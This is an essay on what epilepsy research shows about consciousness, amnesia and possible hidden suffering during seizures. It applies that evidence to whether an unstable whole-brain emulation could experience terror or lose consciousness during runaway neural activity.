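People vary more than the rats did. In *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016) recorded 1,032 absence seizures in 39 children and adolescents. The patients watched letters on a screen and pressed a button either at every letter or, in a harder task, only at an X. Correct responses fell from 84% between seizures to 36% during them in the harder task, and from 83% to 58% in the easier one.

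These averages are misleading, because in most seizures the patient responded either to nearly everything or to almost nothing. The same child could have both kinds of seizure. Guo and colleagues called a seizure "impaired" if the patient responded correctly to less than 25% of the targets, and "spared" if to more than 75%.

Impaired and spared seizures involved the same widespread networks, but impaired seizures affected them more strongly. Over the front of the head, slow-wave power rose to about 50 times its baseline in impaired seizures and 25 times in spared ones. Impaired seizures also lasted longer, at 7.9 seconds on average compared with 3.8. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the stronger brain changes were present from the start, and on the scans they began about 10 seconds earlier.

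In the rats, too, cortical firing began to drift downward more than a minute before the seizure, and licking slowed over the last 40 seconds or so. An absence seizure may therefore do more harm when it starts in a brain that is already vulnerable.

The human result also counts against an idea Blumenfeld favored in 2005, that variation between absence seizures might depend on which networks they disrupt. The later study, which Blumenfeld co-authored, points to intensity instead. The comparison is weaker within individual patients. Only 11 had suitable scans of both kinds of seizure, and although the changes were larger in their impaired seizures, the difference was not statistically significant.

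Impairment also depends on the task. In the older studies that Blumenfeld reviewed, patients often kept up a simple tapping rhythm during an absence seizure but had more trouble counting aloud, and even more trouble answering questions. Some could not speak but turned to look at the examiner. Others said nothing during the seizure but answered the question when it ended, so they must have taken it in. Even discharges with no obvious effect on behavior could slow people's reactions. These differences make it hard to say exactly when a person stops being conscious.

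### Opposite changes with similar effects

Both too much and too little activity in the association cortex seem able to abolish consciousness. Blumenfeld made this argument in 2005, before most of the recordings from awake animals and individual human neurons were available. The later results broadly support it, although some of the best measurements come from other parts of the cortex:

| | Focal seizure with impaired consciousness | Focal-to-bilateral tonic-clonic seizure | Absence seizure |
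|---|---|---|---|
| Where researchers measured neurons | Frontal cortex of mice | Human cortex away from the seizure's origin | Somatosensory cortex of rats |
| Change in activity | Combined signal 19% weaker | Firing rate 83–235% higher | Firing rate 22% lower |
| Main pattern | Sleep-like slow waves | Intense fast activity with slow waves | Repeated spikes and waves |
| Responses | Often impaired, sometimes normal | Lost in nearly all cases | Often impaired, sometimes normal |

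The average firing rate of a simulated brain is therefore a poor guide to whether it is conscious, as it is to whether it is afraid. A high rate might mean something like a tonic-clonic seizure, or intense activity in a few regions while the rest of the brain works normally. A normal or low rate doesn't show whether the brain is conscious either, since a person can become unresponsive even when firing hardly changes.

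Sleep-like silence, a rigid rhythm and excessive spiking could all take away consciousness by preventing the association cortex from exchanging varied information. The drop in signal complexity during temporal lobe seizures fits this idea. But El Youssef and colleagues excluded seizures that became tonic-clonic, so their results can't show whether complexity also falls when the cortex becomes overactive.

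For a simulation, it would be more useful to measure how varied the activity is in each region and how well signals from one region still affect another. A saturated network in which every neuron fires at fixed intervals would probably score low on both. A network with a local seizure might score low in only one region, like the patients who remained conscious while signals in their temporal lobes lost complexity.

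### Staying aware during bilateral seizures

Blumenfeld notes that generalized seizures don't always cause unconsciousness, as they should if they truly involved the whole brain. He cites people who had painful clonic and tonic-clonic seizures while fully conscious. Another report describes a diffuse spike-and-wave discharge that continued for nine years without changing the person's behavior or causing intellectual decline. People may also remain conscious during atypical absence seizures and absence status epilepticus, in which the discharge lasts much longer than usual.

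People can also respond during a seizure that moves both sides of the body, yet not remember it later. Beniczky and colleagues describe a man who could repeat words during a seizure that moved all his limbs, but who remembered nothing afterward. His responses suggest he remained conscious to some degree, though they don't show how much he experienced.

Such cases are possible because a seizure can affect both sides of the body without disabling the whole cortex. Even in the tonic-clonic seizures that Juan and colleagues studied, about 31% of recording sites did not meet the criterion for being part of the seizure. If a seizure spares enough of the association cortex, the person might stay aware while their muscles convulse. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has recorded enough of these exceptional seizures from inside the brain.

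Awareness during a full tonic-clonic seizure seems to be rare. In Juan and colleagues' study, every patient whose behavior they could score became unresponsive once the seizure had generalized. But awareness may seem rarer than it is, because a generalized tonic-clonic seizure impairs consciousness by definition, so doctors may put a convulsion with preserved awareness in another category.

The painful cases are the most worrying for an emulation. They suggest that it could stay aware during a seizure-like state on both sides of its simulated brain, and that it might suffer if it did.

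## Telling unconsciousness from amnesia and unresponsiveness

A person who doesn't react during a seizure, or has no memory of it afterward, may still have been conscious. A seizure can block a person's reactions, keep the brain from storing a memory or destroy one it has already stored. The usual conclusion that people feel nothing during a tonic-clonic seizure rests on their not reacting during it and, in most cases, remembering nothing afterward.

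### Why a patient may have nothing to report

Absence seizures are the most plausible example of seizures without experience. Beniczky and colleagues describe an 8-year-old boy whose eyes roll back several times a day. He is unresponsive for a few seconds, then resumes what he was doing as if nothing had happened. In *Brain mechanisms of altered conscious states during epileptic seizures*, Cavanna and Monaco (2009) define both absence and tonic-clonic seizures as unresponsiveness without any experience. But even absence seizures leave some doubt, because patients can occasionally repeat test words spoken to them during the seizure.

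A 41-year-old man with a tumor in his left temporal lobe was conscious during his seizures, although his wife said he didn't respond when she spoke to him. In a recorded seizure, he followed gestures but not spoken commands, because the seizure had temporarily taken away his language. He remembered everything afterward. Another man, aged 28, screamed, punched and kicked without answering anyone, and he too could recall it afterward. If either man had also forgotten the seizure, only his reactions to wordless cues would have shown that he was conscious.

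Sometimes the brain seems not to store the experience at all. An 18-year-old woman followed instructions and repeated test words throughout a seizure but could not recall any of it when staff interviewed her.

A memory may also form and then disappear. A 15-year-old girl told staff about a rising feeling in her stomach and a sense of fear. She then became agitated and stopped responding, and later she could not recall the episode. A 38-year-old man's seizures also began with fear and went on to a full convulsion, but he still remembered the fear, which he described as "something paralyzed me".

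Testing both responses and recall gives four combinations:

| | Remembers the seizure | Doesn't remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Responds during it | Conscious | Probably conscious, but kept no memory |
| Doesn't respond | Conscious at least in part, but unable to understand or react | Unconscious, or conscious with no way to show it then or later |

Nearly all tonic-clonic seizures belong in the bottom right cell, where the two tests cannot determine whether the person was conscious. The position paper by Beniczky and colleagues quotes the neurologist Pierre Gloor's list of what consciousness includes: attending and perceiving, relating perceptions to personal memories, remembering recent events, and reacting voluntarily. A seizure could abolish the last two while the person still perceives.

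### Auras that patients forget

The most direct way to test a patient's denial is to compare it with what the patient did during the seizure. *Amnesia of the epileptic aura* (Schutz, 1995) reports a six-month study that captured 108 seizures with auras on video in 23 patients. Patients remembered the aura less often when the seizure was more severe. In the 88 seizures also recorded with EEG, patients remembered 97% of auras with no EEG change and 94% of those with changes on one side of the brain, but only 73% of those with changes on both sides.

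These figures show how much a denial is worth. Suppose that half of all seizures of some type begin with an aura, that patients forget a share $f$ of their auras, and that nobody reports an aura they didn't have. The probability that a patient who reports no aura had one anyway is then

$$P = \frac{f}{1+f}$$

If patients forget 3% of their auras, $P$ is about 3%, so a denial is strong evidence. If they forget 27%, $P$ is 21%. If a severe seizure made them forget 90%, $P$ would be 47%, close to the 50% we started with, so a denial would be almost no evidence. The real rate of forgetting may be higher than Schutz's figures, because an aura can be counted as forgotten only if someone noticed it. The study probably missed auras that were too short or too disabling for the patient to signal.

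The later seizure may have erased these memories, or the brain may never have stored them. The link with seizure severity suggests erasure, while the link with EEG changes during the aura itself suggests a failure to store. These explanations are hard to separate because auras with more widespread EEG changes also tended to lead to more severe seizures.

Three patients never remembered their aura when a tonic-clonic seizure followed, and two of them had epilepsy in both temporal lobes. Three patients had only a transient amnesia for their aura, so the memory must have existed while they couldn't retrieve it. This complicates the question of whether forgotten auras were erased or never stored. A doctor who asks too soon may record "no aura" for someone who will remember one later.

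Schutz also looked at what patients said about their auras when they entered the hospital. Seizures had a localized EEG pattern in 82% of the 51 patients who said they had auras, compared with 24% of the 17 who said they had none. People with widespread seizures may have fewer auras, or they may forget them.

### Behaving normally and remembering nothing

In a few seizures, amnesia is the only symptom. Kawaguchi, Inoue and colleagues, in *Pure amnestic seizure*, searched the records of 401 patients with electrodes inside the skull and found three who talked and behaved normally during seizures they could not remember afterward. Staff tested them thoroughly during the seizures and found nothing else wrong. The discharges stayed in the inner parts of both temporal lobes, which the brain needs to form new memories, and the amnesia began when fast activity had spread to both sides.

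Three in 401 is less than 1%, but these seizures are easy to miss. *Classification of transient epileptic amnesia attacks* notes that neither the patient nor anyone nearby notices a problem during a purely amnestic attack. The patient discovers only later that minutes or hours are missing from memory.

The obvious interpretation is that these people were conscious but their brains stored no memory of it. Kawaguchi's patients might instead have held conversations while experiencing little or nothing. Cavanna, Rickards and Ali (2011), in *What makes a simple partial seizure complex?*, include "zombie-like" states among the effects of seizures in the inner temporal lobe, and Cavanna and Monaco think that such seizures can impair experience while leaving responses intact.

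Nobody can rule that out, but unconscious processing would have to do a lot. The patients passed broad tests of their mental abilities, and their discharges barely spread to the surrounding cortex. People who lose only some of their memories in a related kind of attack often notice that something is wrong and keep asking about it. It would be odd if they were conscious of their failing memory while people whose attacks were otherwise milder were conscious of nothing.

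*Failure to recall (but not to remember)* (1996) describes a patient with pure amnesia during nonconvulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure without convulsions. The EEG discharge was generalized and strongest at the front of the head, but the patient's consciousness did not seem altered. So a person can have a widespread discharge and amnesia without being obviously unconscious.

### Questions and commands during a seizure

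Good testing during a seizure tries to distinguish failures to understand, to move and to remember. *A machine‐learning approach for predicting impaired consciousness in absence epilepsy* describes such testing at the Danish Epilepsy Center. When the EEG showed that an absence seizure had begun, staff might say the patient's name, tap the patient, or ask the patient to raise their arms, repeat words or name objects they were shown. When the discharge ended, staff asked what the patient remembered of the words, objects or tests.

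Hospitals often don't test recall after a seizure. *Evaluating Consciousness and Awareness During Focal Seizures* examines 121 seizures in 48 patients. Staff tested responsiveness in 101 of them and recall in only 38, so in most of these seizures nobody could have told whether the patient had stored the experience in memory. Recall tests don't help with very young children. A 21-month-old girl in the practical guide stared without blinking for 46 seconds while fiddling with her pacifier, and the guide leaves her state of consciousness out of the classification.

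The Responsiveness in Epilepsy Scale scores this kind of testing. *Impaired consciousness in epilepsy investigated by a prospective responsiveness in epilepsy scale* used it over 1,420 hours of monitoring and captured 59 seizures in 18 patients. Responses were worst during and after tonic-clonic seizures, less impaired in focal seizures and hardly affected in auras. Patients with the lowest scores during a seizure took longer to recover and had poorer memory afterward.

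Unresponsiveness and amnesia tend to occur together, so tests of responsiveness and memory can rarely correct each other. This makes hidden experience hard to detect. Unconsciousness would explain why the two coincide, but so would a seizure severe enough to disable movement, language and memory separately.

The choice of test can also create a false pattern. Some studies found that patients more often stay conscious when a seizure affects the right temporal lobe. The review *What Does Epilepsy Tell Us About the Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* points out that most such studies relied on spoken answers, and most people's language depends on the left side of the brain. A study that tested patients with unpleasant physical stimuli found no difference between the sides. Even so, researchers have treated responses during automatic movements as a stand-in for consciousness, according to *Preserved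 ictal responsiveness in right mesial temporal lobe epilepsy*. Although a meaningful response is good evidence that someone is conscious, the lack of one is much weaker evidence that they aren't, particularly if the only test was a spoken question.

### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask patients directly about their seizures. In *Measuring the level and content of consciousness during epileptic seizures*, Cavanna, Mula and colleagues (2008) developed the 20-item Ictal Consciousness Inventory from interviews, earlier research and expert advice, and tried it on 110 patients at three Italian clinics. Patients report whether they knew where they were and what time it was, noticed other people, understood speech, could reply, and could control their gaze and actions. These answers give a score for the level of consciousness, and a separate scale scores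 its contents.

On these two scales, the review describes an aura as a normal level of consciousness with unusually intense contents. If the seizure spreads widely, both the level and the contents fall sharply. But a patient who was terrified for ten seconds and then forgot it would score the same as one who felt nothing, because the questionnaire records only what the patient remembers.

*Ictal consciousness in epilepsy and non-epileptic attack disorder* (2010) compares 66 outpatients with epilepsy and 29 with nonepileptic attacks, which look like seizures but involve no epileptic discharge. Patients filled in the inventory once for each witnessed attack they recalled, 167 in all. Those with nonepileptic attacks scored higher for both level and contents of consciousness. They may have been more conscious and had more vivid experiences, or they may just have remembered more, since an epileptic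 discharge can interfere directly with memory.

Asking patients sooner after a seizure helps a little. Johanson, Valli and colleagues (2008), in *Content analysis of subjective experiences in partial epileptic seizures*, collected 262 descriptions from 40 patients immediately after their focal seizures. Patients mostly described bodily and other sensations, hallucinations and thoughts. Most of the experiences were bizarre or distorted, yet the patients could still behave appropriately, so a witness could easily underestimate how strange the seizure felt to the patient.

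A companion study, *Alterations in the contents of consciousness in partial epileptic seizures*, used a general questionnaire about conscious experience to compare patients' seizures with their normal state. Almost every aspect of experience changed during seizures, and each patient's reports stayed similar from one seizure to the next. This consistency makes it less likely that patients were inventing stories to fill gaps in memory, although someone who has described many seizures may fall into a habitual description. Neither study covers seizures that were generalized from the start. Questioning patients soon after a seizure also cannot recover memories that never formed.

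Nani and Cavanna, in *The quantitative measurement of consciousness during epileptic seizures*, compare the inventory with two scales that clinicians use. Combining all three would identify patients who responded during a seizure or remembered it afterwards, even if they didn't do both. It would still miss an experience that the patient neither showed nor remembered.

### Distress at the beginning and end of a convulsion

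A person could feel distress during a tonic-clonic seizure and never report it. The case for this is strongest when the seizure starts focally, because the person is often conscious at the start, may feel fear, and may lose the memory once the seizure spreads. Some people who say their convulsions come without warning probably do have a warning each time but forget it.

Seizures that are generalized from the start leave less time for alarm, but some still leave a little. In one case, a 17-year-old girl's arms jerked suddenly when she woke up, and within seconds she stiffened and convulsed. If she was conscious during the jerks, she had a moment to feel alarmed.

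Recovery lasts longer, and some experience probably remains during it, since the review describes the confusion and drowsiness after a convulsion as a *reduced* level of consciousness with reduced contents. That experience may be unpleasant. The League's list of postictal symptoms includes headache, temporary blindness, weakness on one side and loss of language, and a confused person may not know why these are happening. Confusion could make the symptoms more frightening or blunt the fear.

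People can also be active during a period they later forget. *Epileptic amnesic syndrome* (1992) describes 13 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, nine of whom had attacks of amnesia after their seizures. During these attacks they could still perform complex actions. These cases show that a brain can recover enough for complicated behavior before it can form lasting memories. The patients' seizures were mild, however, so the cases don't show what people experience after a convulsion.

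Brain recordings offer the best reply because they don't depend on what the patient remembers. During a convulsive seizure, intense activity takes over much of the cortex. If the seizure were just an amnestic seizure with shaking, the cortex outside the inner temporal lobes should work more or less normally, as it seems to have done in Kawaguchi's patients. After the convulsion, the EEG is either suppressed (almost flat) or shows irregular slow activity. A patient with an almost flat EEG is unlikely to be suffering. These recordings are good evidence against hidden terror at the height of most tonic-clonic seizures and immediately after them.

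It is less convincing for the seconds before the convulsion and the later part of recovery. Before the convulsion, much of the cortex may still be working. Sleep-like slow waves don't seem to explain why patients stop responding then, so there is no well-established sign of unconsciousness to look for. During recovery, brain activity returns to normal gradually, and nobody knows when experience resumes.

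The reply is also circular. Researchers identified the brain signs of unconsciousness by comparing seizures that patients responded during or remembered with seizures where they did neither. If some of the unresponsive patients were having experiences that they forgot, the researchers put them in the wrong group. The resemblance to deep sleep and anesthesia helps, but there too, scientists depend largely on what people report when they wake up.

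In rare cases, people stay aware during a convulsion, which is another reason for caution. Griessenauer, Goli and Dewolfe (2010), in *Secondarily generalized clonic tonic clonic seizure with retained consciousness*, describe a 58-year-old woman who stayed conscious during a prolonged convulsive seizure that had spread to both sides.

### Whether forgotten suffering matters

Suppose a seizure contains ten seconds of terror that the person will never remember. On one view, it is as bad as any other ten seconds of equally intense terror, because terror is bad while it is happening and forgetting it later can't change how it felt. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines an operation that patients must undergo awake and without painkillers, after which a drug makes them forget it. Parfit was mainly interested in why people care more about future pain than past pain,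 but the example also shows that a patient can reasonably dread this afternoon's operation while knowing they will have forgotten it by tonight.

Babies are another example. Adults don't remember being in pain as infants, and few people would say that this made the pain unimportant.

On the opposing view, much of the harm of suffering comes afterward. Someone who doesn't remember a frightening seizure should be spared at least some of the dread and lasting anxiety it can cause. People also accept sedatives for unpleasant medical procedures partly because the drugs prevent memories, which suggests they care about remembering.

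A more radical version holds that suffering matters only if it becomes part of someone's life, and that a few disconnected seconds of it do not. This is hard to accept for the man described earlier, who spoke coherently about his terror of dying and then forgot it. He knew whom he was talking to and what he was afraid of. The argument is stronger for a confused moment in which a person has no thoughts about past or future, but its defenders would still have to explain why agony is bad only when it is part of a longer life.

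Forgetting a seizure may not prevent all its aftereffects either. One proposed explanation for patients' lasting anxiety is that repeated fear during seizures trains the amygdala. This might happen even if they don't remember being afraid.

The case for discounting forgotten suffering therefore shows that such suffering usually does less harm overall, but not that it does none. How much it matters depends on its intensity, length and frequency. If a patient has one seizure a month, ten seconds of terror during each adds up to two minutes a year. Twenty minutes of frightened confusion after each adds up to four hours, even if the patient remembers none of it.

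## What an unstable emulation might experience

In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Anders Sandberg answers a question about what evidence could show that a software copy of an animal's brain lacked the animal's consciousness. He says the simple case is electrical activity unlike anything in the real animal, because then the copy isn't close to the original. The counterpart of an epileptic seizure would probably also suggest a lack of consciousness, he says, "but now we are getting closer to something that might be worrisome."

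Seizure-like activity in an emulation makes it less likely that the emulation is conscious at that moment. But only a fairly brainlike system can have anything like a seizure, so the activity also makes it more likely that the emulation can be conscious at other moments, including the ones just before.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. As quoted by Ars Technica, it holds that an emulation should be "treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence." A seizure need not count as countervailing evidence, because the corresponding animal would also be having a seizure. When a dog convulses, people try to end the seizure and look after the dog when it wakes, even though it is probably unconscious during the seizure.

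Assume, as before, that a faithful emulation could be conscious. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, work out what "faithful" would have to mean. If consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organization, a simulation shares the brain's conscious properties when its own physical states affect one another in the same way, and would respond in the same way to disturbances. A movie of a brain fails this test, and so does a connectome sitting in a file. No copy will be exact, so Kanai and Ma add a version for approximate ones:

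$$d_Q(Q(B), Q(M)) < L\varepsilon$$

Here $B$ is the brain, $M$ is the copy, and $Q$ is a property of their experience. The left side is how much the two differ in $Q$. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the most they can differ in organization, and $L$ is the most that $Q$ can change per unit of change in organization. If $L$ is modest, a small error in the copy makes only a small difference to what it feels.

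Both quantities may be large for unstable networks. Kanai and Ma allow the difference in organization to include which stable states a system can settle into. By that measure, two networks with nearly identical wiring can differ greatly, as in the macaque model. An emulation whose activity runs away under input its original handles easily is therefore a poor copy in at least one important respect. $L$ may also be very large wherever consciousness switches on or off abruptly. The emulation could still be conscious, but both points weaken the inference from what a patient feels to what the emulation would feel.

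### Global runaway and unconsciousness

The most reassuring argument about unstable emulations runs as follows:

1. A brain like ours is conscious only while its association cortex exchanges varied information.
2. Runaway excitation throughout the network stops that exchange.
3. An emulation works like the brain it copies.
4. So an emulation is unconscious while runaway excitation fills its whole network.

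Premise 2 is easiest to defend for a saturated network. In the earlier one-population example, with an outside input of 15, one extra unit of input raises the resting population's output by about 0.43 spikes per second before any feedback, but the saturated population's by only 0.015. Neurons already firing near their maximum rate barely respond to one another, however many spikes they exchange.

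The premise is less secure for other high-activity states. Nobody has ruled out that Gewaltig's irregular, self-sustained networks could carry varied information. A network that bursts in synchrony about once a second also has long pauses between bursts. People seem to be unconscious during the similar jerking phase of a convulsion, which is somewhat reassuring, but their cortex is also abnormal between jerks, whereas a simple model might behave normally between bursts.

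The evidence for premise 1 comes partly from seizures that people may have experienced and then forgotten. Merker would reject the premise altogether, because his *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) places the basic mechanism of consciousness in the upper brainstem. The rare cases in which people stay aware during bilateral convulsions don't refute the argument, but they show that the word "whole" in its conclusion is essential.

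I find no good reason to fear the height of a truly global, saturated runaway.

 The argument doesn't cover the seconds before the runaway becomes global, though, or any recovery afterward.

### Limbic runaway and terror

The limbic circuits, which include the amygdala and hippocampus, deal with emotion and memory. An argument for expecting terror starts from them:

1. In people, a seizure in these circuits can cause terror while the person is still conscious.
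2. Runaway excitation in an emulation could stay within the corresponding circuits.
3. An emulation works like the brain it copies.
4. So limbic runaway could terrify an emulation.

This supports the claim that an unstable emulation could have such experiences, but concluding that it would have them requires a much stronger first premise. Stimulating the amygdala usually causes no fear, and El Youssef and colleagues report that seizures alter consciousness in 60 to 80% of people with temporal lobe epilepsy. If an emulation were like a randomly chosen adult with this condition, it would have about a 15% chance of being prone to unpleasant emotional auras. That figure is a rough guide at best, because an emulation's faults lie wherever its builders made mistakes rather than where epilepsy tends to start.

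Premise 2 has some support from medicine. Temporal lobe epilepsy is the most common focal epilepsy, which suggests that these circuits are easily pushed into seizure, and an accurate copy would have the same weakness. *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (Krzanowski and Krzanowski, 2023) makes the same point about mental illness, arguing that an emulation that reproduces all the functions of a human brain also reproduces its capacity for disorder. Flaws in construction are a second source of problems. Existing models offer less support, since the macaque model's worst loop joined two frontal areas and the fly model's was in the circuit for smell.

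Premise 3 is the weakest if the limbic circuits saturate instead of having a realistic seizure. A fear circuit stuck at its maximum rate might send the rest of the brain a constant alarm, or it might send nothing useful, like a damaged circuit, and leave the emulation oddly calm. On Picard's hypothesis, losing a signal from the insula can even feel blissful.

The risk of terror is still serious, because an emulation's frightening aura could last much longer than a patient's. Human auras end within two or three minutes, but a bistable circuit without the slow processes that end real seizures could stay active until someone intervened.

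### A network that was never stable

Some networks run away as soon as they start. One might argue that nobody is there to be frightened:

1. Fear requires a subject, someone who experiences the danger or distress as their own.
2. A brain has a subject only while organized activity sustains a model of itself.
3. A network that ran away at once never had such activity.
4. So it has no subject to frighten.

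The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's account of suffering supports the first premise. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he lists four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a coherent model of itself, and be able to produce states with negative valence. Some of its states must also be "transparent", which roughly means that it experiences them as reality without recognizing them as representations. In the Sentience Institute interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he calls identification with the negative state a core feature of suffering. Pain that a system represents as something happening in its body differs from pain that it experiences as "me hurting".

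Some people think a bad experience doesn't need an owner. Merker borrows a scale from Indian tradition that begins with a bare "This" and later reaches "I am affected by this which is so." He counts even the first step as conscious. If an experience at that step can also be bad, premise 1 might hold for fear but not for suffering in general.

Whether premise 2 supports the conclusion also depends on where the network came from. If its builders scanned an adult brain, the connections that hold that person's memories and sense of self are in place before the simulation starts. A self doesn't need continuous activity, since people whose EEG is nearly flat after a convulsion wake up as themselves. In the unstable copy, though, those connections don't have time to produce organized activity. The argument is stronger for a network assembled from average measurements of many animals, because it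 has no such stored self.

### What the theories require

According to global workspace theory, seizures cause unconsciousness through excessive synchrony between distant brain regions. Bartolomei and Naccache (2011) point out in *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy* that the theory also predicts abrupt transitions between conscious and unconscious states. An emulation might therefore stay conscious until quite late as runaway activity spreads through its whole brain, then lose consciousness suddenly.

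Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from causes inside the physical system. Its central quantity, $\Phi$, measures how much cutting a system at its weakest link changes its causal structure. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) uses the theory to explain why people lose consciousness in generalized seizures even though their neurons fire intensely. Interactions between cortical regions become weak and highly stereotyped, so the whole has little causal structure beyond that of its parts.

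IIT also implies that nearly silent neurons can contribute to experience, because they could have fired and their silence affects what happens next. But switched-off neurons contribute nothing, even though the two look alike on a recording. If that is right, a quiet emulation might be conscious, but one whose neurons had gone quiet through depolarization block would not be, because blocked neurons can't respond.

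Tononi and Koch, though, expect even a faithful brain simulation on an ordinary computer to experience "next to nothing." In their view, the relevant causes are in the chips, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably break down into many small parts with little causal structure, whatever software it ran. They think a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. Kanai and Ma object that treating the hardware elements as the units is also a choice made by an outside observer. They leave open whether one system can support experience at several levels of detail at once, which IIT rules out. The two views disagree on this point for all emulations, not just unstable ones.

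#### Feeling in the brainstem

Merker's theory grew out of epilepsy surgery. In the 1950s, Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper drew on 750 operations in which they had removed pieces of cortex from patients under local anesthetic. The patients kept talking, and removing even large pieces never interrupted their consciousness. When the surgeons stimulated the cortex, they sometimes set off seizures by accident. They saw every type except a seizure with the complete EEG pattern of an absence seizure, whose effect is most purely a loss of consciousness. Penfield and Jasper concluded that a system beneath the cortex integrates the brain's activity.

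Merker places this system between the roof of the midbrain and the structures just below the thalamus. His most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. He spent a week with five of these families and saw the children smile, laugh, fuss, and prefer particular toys and tunes. Some have absence seizures, and their parents can tell when a seizure starts and when the child "is back." This suggests that the children are conscious between seizures, since it is hard to see what a seizure would take away if they were never conscious.

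That isn't proof, because many of these children have some remaining cortex, although Merker doubts that it works, and a child who stops responding may still be experiencing something. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a blog post on the same children, accepts that they are awake and express emotions but says it is hard to tell whether they experience anything.

#### A living body

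Some views would rule out consciousness in any software emulation. Kanai and Ma describe the neuroscientist Anil Seth's biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness may require living processes such as metabolism and self-maintenance. If it does, an emulation could reproduce a seizure exactly and feel nothing. Kanai and Ma reply that defenders of this view must identify what the living material contributes. If another medium can provide it, software might still be conscious.

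A milder view holds that a mind needs a body and surroundings, which a program could simulate. An emulated brain without them might be unable to feel ordinary terror, with its pounding heart and tight stomach. But some of the fear that seizures cause seems to come from discharges in the cortex that represents the body, so an emulation without a body might still feel as if its heart were pounding.

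### Five cases

The table leaves out the living-body view, which gives the same answer throughout. The IIT column assumes hardware with the right physical structure.

| Case | Global workspace | IIT | Brainstem theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated from the start | Unconscious | Almost no experience | Unconscious if the brainstem saturates too |
| Stable for minutes, then tips over | Conscious until coherence becomes excessive | Conscious until interactions become uniform | Conscious until the brainstem fails |
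| Runaway only in temporal-limbic circuits | Conscious if the workspace still works | Probably conscious | Conscious, with strong feeling possible |
| Cortex only | Possibly conscious | Possibly conscious | No feeling |
| Fly brain | Depends on whether flies have a workspace | Perhaps a little experience | Depends on whether flies have an equivalent system |

#### Saturation from the first millisecond

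Even a network with no stable low state takes time to saturate. If the one-population network starts from silence with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, it takes about 160 milliseconds to reach 90 spikes per second at an outside input of 19, just beyond the point where the low state disappears. At an input of 30, it takes about 36 milliseconds.

Tononi and Koch suggest that a single human experience lasts roughly a hundred milliseconds. If so, a badly unstable network would saturate before one experience was over, and a barely unstable one might have time for only one. Any activity in that time would probably be too disorganized to amount to fear. This is the least worrying of the five cases if the brainstem is missing or saturates with everything else. If the brainstem still worked while the cortex was saturated, some raw feeling could continue under Merker's theory, although the intense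 input from the cortex might well disrupt it.

#### A stable emulation that tips over

The third argument does not apply to an emulation that has run normally for several minutes, because by assumption it has been conscious and has had time to notice its surroundings and itself. What it experiences next depends on how fast the runaway activity spreads.

Runaway activity takes two minutes to cross 10 centimeters of cortex at 0.83 millimeters per second, the speed of the wavefront in patients. That leaves plenty of time for an aura. At 100 millimeters per second, the upper end of the range in brain slices with blocked inhibition, it takes one second, which leaves very little. An emulation with realistic inhibition, which fails step by step, could therefore have a longer conscious onset than a crude one that fails all at once, so improving the model could make its seizures worse to go through.

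Recovery also depends on the quality of the emulation. A crude emulation stays saturated until someone stops the program. In a better one, the seizure may end on its own and be followed by many minutes of something like postictal confusion. If the comparison with patients holds at all, those minutes could contain more experience than the seizure.

#### Runaway in temporal-limbic circuits

Of the experiences an unstable emulation might have, terror has the most direct support from human evidence. Patients usually escape it by losing consciousness, but an emulation might not. If a constant input replaces its arousal systems, runaway limbic activity can't suppress that input, and the rest of the cortex might stay fully awake until the runaway activity stopped. Excessive synchrony could still cause unconsciousness, but nobody knows how often it would do so on its own.

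Patients' reports don't link more neural firing to worse feelings, but Sandberg told Ars Technica that software might experience something worse than suffering as we know it. The reports can't rule that out, because no patient has had an amygdala fire constantly at 500 spikes per second.

The emulation might also have no way to complain. Sandberg, quoted in Gizmodo, worries that emulations may lead lives "not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes. Of the five cases, this one has the most potential for long, intense suffering, though terror is not the most likely result.

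#### A cortex without the rest of the brain

Isolated human cortex tends to fall into a sleep-like state. Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by disconnecting a large part of one hemisphere but leaving it in place with its blood supply. Neuroscience News reports that Marcello Massimini and colleagues found slow waves in the disconnected cortex years after surgery, while the patients were awake. A cortex-only emulation might also enter this state without its normal input, or its builders might supply enough artificial input to keep it active.

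Merker would say that a cortex-only emulation couldn't feel fear during runaway activity, because it lacks the system that makes experience possible. LeDoux places the conscious feeling of fear in cortical circuits, so his view leaves the possibility open. A cortex-only emulation has no amygdala or hypothalamus, but it does have an insula, and two of the Madrid children felt terror when discharges reached theirs, though their insulas were part of complete brains. Tononi and Koch ask what it is like to be an island of working brain tissue, "if it feels like anything at all." On present evidence, a cortex-only emulation is less likely to feel terror than a whole brain, but I wouldn't put the chance at zero.

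#### A fly-scale model

We can infer almost nothing about flies from clinical evidence. Tononi and Koch doubt that the neural signs of consciousness in mammals apply to invertebrates, so a seizure-like pattern in a fly model doesn't show unconsciousness, and activity in some fly counterpart of the amygdala wouldn't show fear. We also can't rule out consciousness just because a brain is small. A bee has only about 800,000 nerve cells, but they form circuits up to ten times as dense as those of our cortex. Tononi and Koch can't say whether such a brain is more like the human cortex or the cerebellum, which contains most of our neurons but apparently contributes little to consciousness.

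Behavior doesn't help much in judging whether an emulation is sentient. In the Sentience Institute interview, Metzinger doubts that insects are flexible enough to meet one of his tests for sentience. He also considers a sleep-wake cycle a good sign of it. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes a related test for children without a cortex: looking for distinct phases of sleep like our own. The fly models built so far are silent until they receive input, so they have no sleep to test.

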